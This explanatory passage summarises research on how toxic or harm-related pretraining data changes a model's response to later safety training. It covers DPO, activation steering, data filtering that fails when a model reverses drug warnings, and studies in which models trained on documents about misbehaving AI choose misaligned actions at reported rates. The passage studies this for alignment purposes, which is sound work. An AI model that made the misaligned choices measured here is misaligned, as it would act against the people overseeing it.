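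Developers often filter toxic text out of pretraining data. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether this makes the finished model less toxic. They pretrained models with 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text, adding different amounts of posts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive content, up to 25% of the data.

Before any correction, models pretrained on more toxic text generally produced more toxic output. On prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of statements about minority groups, their output averaged a toxicity score of 41.4 out of 100 with clean data and 49.5 with 10% toxic data. After post-training, the models pretrained with 10% toxic data scored lower than those pretrained on clean data.

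| Toxic share of pretraining data | Toxicity after SFT | Toxicity after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.3 | 38.9 |
| 5% | 38.4 | 33.9 |
| 10% | 37.6 | 27.5 |
| 15% | 37.5 | 26.9 |
| 20% | 38.2 | 29.3 |

With clean pretraining data, SFT and DPO had almost the same small effect. With 10% toxic data, DPO lowered the score to 27.5, well below any score it reached with the clean model. SFT gained little from the toxic data by comparison. DPO also trains on rejected answers, so it may benefit more when the model has already learned features of bad answers. But SFT and DPO used different datasets, which may also explain part of the gap.

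The proposed explanation is based on how a model represents toxicity internally. A model represents more concepts than its internal state has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. Li and colleagues measure this overlap by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical. They argue that a concept that is rare in the training data tends to share its direction with others.

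Suppose the direction for toxicity has a cosine of 0.8 with the direction for discussing religion. Moving the model's internal state 5 units away from toxicity also moves it 4 units away from discussing religion. If the cosine is only 0.2, the side effect is 1 unit. A correction can therefore be stronger and do less damage when the model represents the error separately from other topics. DPO on near misses has the same problem, because the model represents the preferred and rejected answers similarly.

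The researchers first tested the idea in a tiny network with four internal dimensions and twelve patterns to represent. Rare patterns overlapped more with others, but the overlap fell as the researchers added examples of the rare ones. In the larger models, simple classifiers applied to the internal states could distinguish toxic from harmless text slightly more accurately when the model had been trained on toxic data.

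Steering, which pushed the model's internal state away from the toxicity direction while it was writing, had the largest effects. Weak steering reduced the toxicity score to 36.3 in the clean model and 16.3 in the model trained with 10% toxic data. This supports the explanation, although steering doesn't teach a model anything. The DPO results are therefore better evidence about learning from correction. Toxicity scores after DPO began to rise again at 20% toxic data, so the benefit of adding it has a limit. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the right amount by experiment.

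The timing study by Sam and colleagues suggests that a clear internal distinction between safe and harmful text helps only if something uses it. The earlier their models read safety data, the more easily a classifier could separate safe from harmful text using the models' internal states. SafeBeam, which relies on the model recognising harmful text, worked best in the models that read safety data earliest. Under ordinary sampling, however, the models with the clearest separation were not the safest.

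Filtering can also fail because a model can work out a bad behaviour from good examples. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) showed this with small models trained on invented facts about drugs. Text counted as harmful only if it told a reader which drug would cause a dangerous outcome, such as heart failure. The researchers removed all such text but kept ordinary warnings that a drug leads to heart failure. The model learned to reverse the warnings. It gave harmful answers to 30.6% of requests when the researchers supplied the start of the reply, and to 43.2% after harmless fine-tuning. The language models that learned "a beautiful five days" from related phrases also filled a gap in their data.

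Removing every mention of a dangerous outcome brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. Inserting a verdict of "Safe" or "Unsafe" after each passage of the pretraining text worked better, with harmful answer rates of 7.6% and 2.2% and 75.0% accuracy on safe questions. Like the labels from Gold's informant, the verdicts mark examples as acceptable or unacceptable without responding to anything the learner has produced. But the researchers also put verdicts into the post-training data, and the model learned to stop writing after "Unsafe", so the changes to the pretraining text don't account for all of the improvement.

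A similar reversal appeared in the model trained on Tice's documents about misbehaving AI throughout pretraining. Before post-training, it chose the misaligned action 51% of the time, compared with 45% for the ordinary model. After post-training, the rates were 21% and 34%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to text about misbehaviour may have made misbehaviour easier to target in post-training, as with toxic text.

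Two other results make this explanation less certain. Models trained on the same kind of documents only in midtraining or at the very end finished post-training at 42% and 43%, worse than the ordinary model. Knowledge of misbehaviour is evidently not enough to make it easy to correct. These models were trained on about a tenth as many of the documents, and shortly before post-training, so either the amount or the timing could explain the worse results.

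The model that read documents about misbehaving AI throughout had also begun to improve before post-training. Its rate of misaligned choices fell substantially in the first 8 billion tokens of midtraining, even though it was still reading those documents just as often. Tice and colleagues have no explanation for this. The models first practised large numbers of multiple-choice questions during midtraining, so its earlier rate may partly reflect trouble with the format.

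The model trained on documents about well-behaved AI still finished far lower, at 9%. Many of those documents described an AI that considered the misaligned action and then rejected it, so the model was exposed to the error as well as the right response.
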